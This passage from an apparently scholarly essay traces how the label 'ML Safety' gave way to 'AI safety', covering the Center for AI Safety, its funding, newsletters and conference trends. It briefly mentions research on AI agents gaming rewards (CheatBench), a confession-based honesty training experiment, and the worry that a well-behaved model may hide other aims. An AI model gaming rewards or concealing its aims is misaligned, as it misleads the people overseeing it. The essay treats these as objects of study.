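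Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2021 definition of ML Safety as an example of the Catastrophic Conception, because it emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". They take "long-tail" to mean roughly "catastrophic". That reading seems too strong for the paper's main text, where a partly hidden stop sign is one of the unusual events a car has to handle. It fits the appendix much better, which includes ratings for preventing permanent catastrophes. They therefore described the paper's purpose more accurately than the wording of its definition.

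The programme also resembles the Engineering Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this conception excludes Bostrom's theoretical arguments, philosophical work on values and proposals to license the training of large models. ML Safety leaves out most of these too, because it covers only ML research. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that they were setting the scope of one agenda, and that work outside it can still count as AI safety.

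That reply is harder to accept because Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers writing about the boundaries of the field, took "ML Safety" as a name for the whole field rather than one part of it. They call the 2021 paper an influential paper "on AI safety" and treat "ML safety", "AI safety" and "AGI safety" as labels that different people use for the same discipline. They care less about labels than about what the discipline includes, because its boundaries affect whom researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts.

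*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI, including standards and how organizations work, and "alignment" for a technical problem within it. ML Safety also treats alignment as only one part of the field, but this paper keeps the field's older name and includes much more than ML research.

### Critics concerned with present harms

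Some critics of AI safety believe that its technical language helps a movement concerned with extinction gain influence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues, along with Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for the criticism that ties to effective altruism and related movements made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Such a critic could say that students join ML Safety to make hospital software more reliable, and that their numbers lend authority to leaders who want governments to worry about extinction. Hendrycks's plan to use interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments to recruit people gives this reading some support. He could reply that the 2021 paper strongly supports research on fairness and ethics, although it doesn't cover these subjects. The critic might say that such support is easy to write, but Hendrycks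 also told alignment researchers to stop ignoring near-term concerns, in a newsletter that few AI ethicists were likely to read.

Bo and colleagues criticize the 2021 paper on different grounds, citing it as an example of the "dominant risk frameworks" that emphasize technical problems and neglect harms people experience when they use AI, such as manipulation, emotional dependence and the loss of skills. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a 2026 conference that both groups attend. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that studies of people were valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value them less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Many of the interviewees probably favored such studies already, since they had volunteered to talk about them.

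Bo and colleagues summarize work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found four ways in which the ethics and safety communities deal with each other: open confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and attempts to connect the two. The 2021 paper's statement about fairness and ethics looks like coexistence, because it supports that work but leaves it to others. In May 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of the paper by Hendrycks under its original title, so at least one ethics organization was willing to introduce "ML Safety" to its readers.

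### Did the name divide people or join them?

Some outsiders objected to the programme's restriction to technical, measurable work. The reader of the forum series wanted more theory, and Bo and colleagues wanted more studies of people. "ML" describes this restriction accurately, but the forum reader objected to it in a series called "Pragmatic AI Safety", and Bo and colleagues did not comment on the name. If the name itself had kept people out, they should have noticed, but these critics would probably have made the same complaints under either name.

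The course looks more like a boundary object, since people could study the same lectures either to help prevent human extinction or to learn about reliable ML. Benchmarks can let people in ML work together without sharing the same aims, as strict collecting instructions did at the museum Star and Griesemer studied. A student can try to raise an anomaly detector's score without knowing what the benchmark's designer fears.

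The oil and gas engineer wanted to judge whether the work would achieve its purpose, which he couldn't do from a score. He had to know which purpose the lectures served, and he couldn't tell from the name "ML safety" because it fitted both of the purposes he had in mind. The name's vagueness may have made it easier for the two audiences to share a course, but none of these readers gives the name as a reason for taking an interest in the programme or staying away.

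## The organisers' later return to "AI safety"

The organisers of "ML Safety" were already using "AI safety" in the name of their own organisation seven months after they introduced the term. They used both names for a while, then put "AI safety" on nearly everything they made for the general public. If they chose "ML Safety" to avoid stigma, they should have used it less as the stigma faded, whereas if they chose it because it described their work, they should have used it less only for work that went beyond machine learning.

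### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that ran the ML Safety course. The Center's entry in Cause IQ's database of American non-profits, *Center for AI Safety*, gives its formation date as April 2022. The organizers announced the ML Safety Scholars programme a month later. In August, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* presented the course as "a project of the Center for AI Safety". The Center also hosted the ML Safety Workshop that year. Apart from the 2021 paper and the newsletter, the main "ML Safety" projects came from an organization that already had "AI Safety" in its name.

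No public explanation of the Center for AI Safety's name is known. Its *About us* page describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" but does not discuss the name.

Money may have played a part. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records that the funder recommended $5,160,000 for the Center's general support in November 2022. The funder recommended another $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022. The two grants total $6.59 million, and Cause IQ lists the Center's total revenue for 2022 as $6.66 million. If the Center counted both grants that year, nearly all its money came from a funder that already had a programme on risks from advanced AI and so did not need a milder name than "AI safety".

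The name also suited the Center's work better than "Center for ML Safety" would have, because the Center advised policymakers and employed philosophers. The 2021 paper's definition of ML Safety research covers a robustness workshop but not a fellowship for philosophers. When Open Philanthropy recommended a further $4,025,729 in April 2023, it added advocacy to its description of the Center's work.

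The Center did little to keep the name "AI safety" away from students. *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety course*, a notice for the spring 2023 class, uses both names in its title and says that the Center runs the course. The notice appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where few readers would have objected to the older name. But students who came from elsewhere and disliked that name would still have found it in the Center's own.

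### Extinction in one sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of major AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning. The Center counts 600 signatories in total, whom it describes as "leading AI researchers and public figures".

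Twenty months earlier, Hendrycks and his co-authors had put the phrase "permanent catastrophe" in an appendix. Now he was asking ML researchers to sign a text that used the word "extinction" and had no benchmark or research problem to soften it. Once Hinton and Bengio had signed, it was much harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction that no serious researcher believed.

The statement is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because people who disagreed did not sign. Signing takes a minute, so a signature doesn't show that someone would spend years changing their research. We also can't infer from the statement how an anonymous reviewer would treat a paper that mentions extinction.

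The Center kept its milder vocabulary afterwards. Its *About us* page mentions the statement and repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but leaves out the word "extinction". The page uses "societal-scale risks" where Open Philanthropy, describing the same organization, writes "existential risks". The Center was still cautious in how it referred to extinction while using the name "AI safety", which suggests that its caution never depended on the term "ML".

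On the same page, the Center reports that it has trained 300 students in "technical AI safety" and that more than 500 ML researchers have taken part in its "AI safety events". These figures presumably include people who joined activities called "ML Safety", which would mean that the Center counts its earlier work under the older name.

### A textbook on ethics and society

Hendrycks later wrote a textbook called *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The title adds society and ethics, which the 2021 paper had left to others, and "ML" would have been too narrow for all three subjects. Before publication, Hendrycks shared the chapter on complex systems on LessWrong under the name Dan H, describing it as a discussion of such systems and "their application to AI safety". The ML Safety course had covered some of the same topics, but for students with a background in deep learning.

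Hendrycks also seems to have come to see the main danger as one that ML research could not fix. He became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although the Center's newsletter had warned that a new company would increase competition and leave less time for safety. In TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he said that the warning still stood and that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". Someone who believes that will want to study companies and governments as well as models. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he discussed the textbook along with autocracy and the race between companies and between armed forces. The 2021 paper also discusses competition, in the story of Boeing, but as a reason to start technical research early.

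The Center taught the course again from June to August, according to the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* notice, and no later class is known. The lectures still circulate under a different title. UDAO's *AI Safety*, an entry in an online course directory, offers a "full course" by the Center's founder. It describes the contents as "machine learning safety", lists the four areas of the 2021 paper and recommends a solid background in deep learning. The Center may not have chosen the new title, but whoever did apparently expected "AI Safety" to attract more students.

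### Two newsletters in 2026

The ML Safety Newsletter still had its original name in 2026. Issue 19 is dated 12 March on the website Alignment Research Feed. One item in the issue, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers were training GPT-5 by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. A quarter of the time, they had the model finish a task and then report whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy, and they trained it on the report instead of the task. The 2021 paper had already included honesty among its problems.

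By then the Center had a second publication, the *AI Safety Newsletter*. In the tenth issue of the older newsletter, Hendrycks and his colleagues said the new one came out more often, covered more than technical papers and was "written for a broader audience". Its 86th issue, published on 24 November 2026, covered Anthropic's stock market listing and lawsuits against AI companies. The Center tells readers in each issue that they need no technical background.

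Each newsletter directs readers to the other. In February 2026 the Center for AI Safety recommended the ML Safety Newsletter "for technical safety research" to readers of the other newsletter. The ML Safety Newsletter issue *Prophet Arena* recommends "our AI safety textbook and course".

The two newsletters also share staff. Alice Blair, who writes the *ML Safety Newsletter*, posts issues of both on LessWrong. On 13 March 2026, a day after issue 19 of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, she posted an issue of the *AI Safety Newsletter* about Anthropic and the US Department of War. She and her colleagues were evidently comfortable with either name and chose the one that suited the publication.

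### What the conferences accepted

Safety research meanwhile became common at the conferences whose reviewers Hendrycks had hoped to win over. Silva and Oduro measured the change in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), using the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover ML and AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

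A language model sorted the papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general ML. A second version of the model reread the safety and ethics papers and removed those in which the topic was only a side issue. By this count, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Much of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

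Silva and Oduro checked the labels with a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper in the first step but only 85% in the second, so the exact counts are less certain than the trend.

Their narrow definition of safety covers research on keeping highly capable systems from acting against people's intentions, escaping control or helping someone cause a catastrophe. Only some of the problems listed in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" fit this definition. Silva and Oduro cite that paper as an older agenda that counts robustness as safety.

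| Kind of research | Class in *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|
| Making a language model resist attacks | Safety |
| Making a specialized image classifier resist attacks | Reliability |
| Estimating how uncertain a specialized model is | Reliability |
| Finding out how models represent things or reason | Safety |
| Explaining a decision to the person it affects | Ethics |
| Measuring social bias in a language model | Usually ethics |

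The effect is large. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a definition that, according to Silva and Oduro, follows the broad "ML safety" agenda. Both studies covered 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research. Silva and Oduro put only 27% of these under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general ML and the rest under ethics. For these scholars, "ML safety" still meant something different from "AI safety" in 2026, and was the broader term on technical matters. That gives the content explanation some support, though "Concrete Problems" had already put robustness under "AI safety" in 2016.

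Even under the narrow definition, 6.4% is a big change. Hendrycks had wanted a third of ML researchers to work on safety. If the share of papers roughly matches the share of researchers, the field was about a fifth of the way to that goal.

It is harder to tell whether the growth reflects less stigma. Silva and Oduro counted papers by topic, so their total could include papers that never used the words "AI safety". They also had data only on accepted papers, so the growth may have come from friendlier reviewers or from researchers submitting far more safety work once chatbots made it useful.

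Most of the accepted papers were of a kind that reviewers had always known how to judge. Nearly 94% relied on automated measurements. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI that schemes or deceives, methods of controlling it, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, and 37% of the abstracts mentioned no harm. Researchers might still have been avoiding talk of catastrophe, or they might have published work on it as preprints and in workshops, which the study left out.

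Silva and Oduro, whose main argument is that AI safety neglects racism, draw a different lesson from this. They think the definition of safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities. They expected some of this separation because they had matched their definition of safety to the one AI companies use, but even when they ignored the classes, they found almost no descriptions of racial harm in safety terms.

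### How "alignment" became respectable

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger describes talking to a researcher who claimed to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". The rise of "alignment" is a useful comparison, because nobody had to rename it.

Krueger's explanation, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, starts with GPT-3. The model could translate "apple" into French, but only if the user first typed a list of other fruits with their translations, so that the French word was the likely next one. Alignment techniques made such tricks unnecessary and turned the model into a product anyone could use. Problems that AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their field "almost overnight".

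The word "alignment" lost some of its meaning along the way. As Krueger points out, getting a model to do what people want is different from getting it to *want* to do it. A system that behaves well might still have other aims, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. The researcher in his story could therefore sincerely claim to be doing alignment and still have no interest in the problem the word was coined for.

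This comes from one conversation with an unnamed person, but alignment training did account for 398 of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. If "alignment" could become respectable by being useful, despite its origins on web forums, a new name may have mattered less to ML Safety than having problems that companies needed to solve.

The word "safety" had meanwhile drawn political opposition, and some people replaced it with "security". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, still uses "safety" in its title, though its secretariat is the UK's AI *Security* Institute. Hendrycks and the Center kept "safety" throughout and changed only the word before it, although anyone choosing names only to escape stigma would by then have been tempted to drop "safety".

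### Less stigma, or a wider subject?

Falling stigma is consistent with the later uses of "AI", but it doesn't explain the Center's name. The statement, the second newsletter and the textbook all used "AI", and all came after 2022, as talk of extinction was becoming more acceptable. But the Center took its name in April 2022, before the stigma had fallen. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and Hendrycks and Woodside called "safety" a toxic word among ML researchers that same year.

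This explanation also doesn't easily account for the ML Safety Newsletter, which kept its name for years after the statement. The Center may have kept the name out of habit or to avoid confusing subscribers, but it was willing to revise the newsletter's other wording, replacing "palatable" with "accessible".

The rival explanation, that the subject had outgrown ML, accounts for the names of the Center and the textbook. It explains less well why the Center also uses "AI safety" for its technical research. The Center's *AI Safety Research* page lists "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" alongside CheatBench, a September 2026 benchmark that measures how often AI agents game their rewards. The 2021 paper called this proxy gaming. The name "ML Safety" would fit CheatBench, but an organization that needs "AI safety" for its policy work has little reason to keep a separate name for its experiments.

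The ML Safety Newsletter also went beyond ML. The Center for AI Safety's *MLSN #9* included a proposal for monitoring and verifying large training runs, which is partly a question of how governments might enforce rules. The tenth issue summarized an overview of catastrophic risks from AI. These topics were as far outside ML as anything in the textbook, but the newsletter's readers were ML researchers. Conversely, the directory's copy of the course offers purely technical lectures to the public as "AI Safety". In both cases the name fits the audience more closely than the subject. Stigma need not be the reason, because specialists can see from "machine learning" that a newsletter is meant for them, while the term means very little to most other people.
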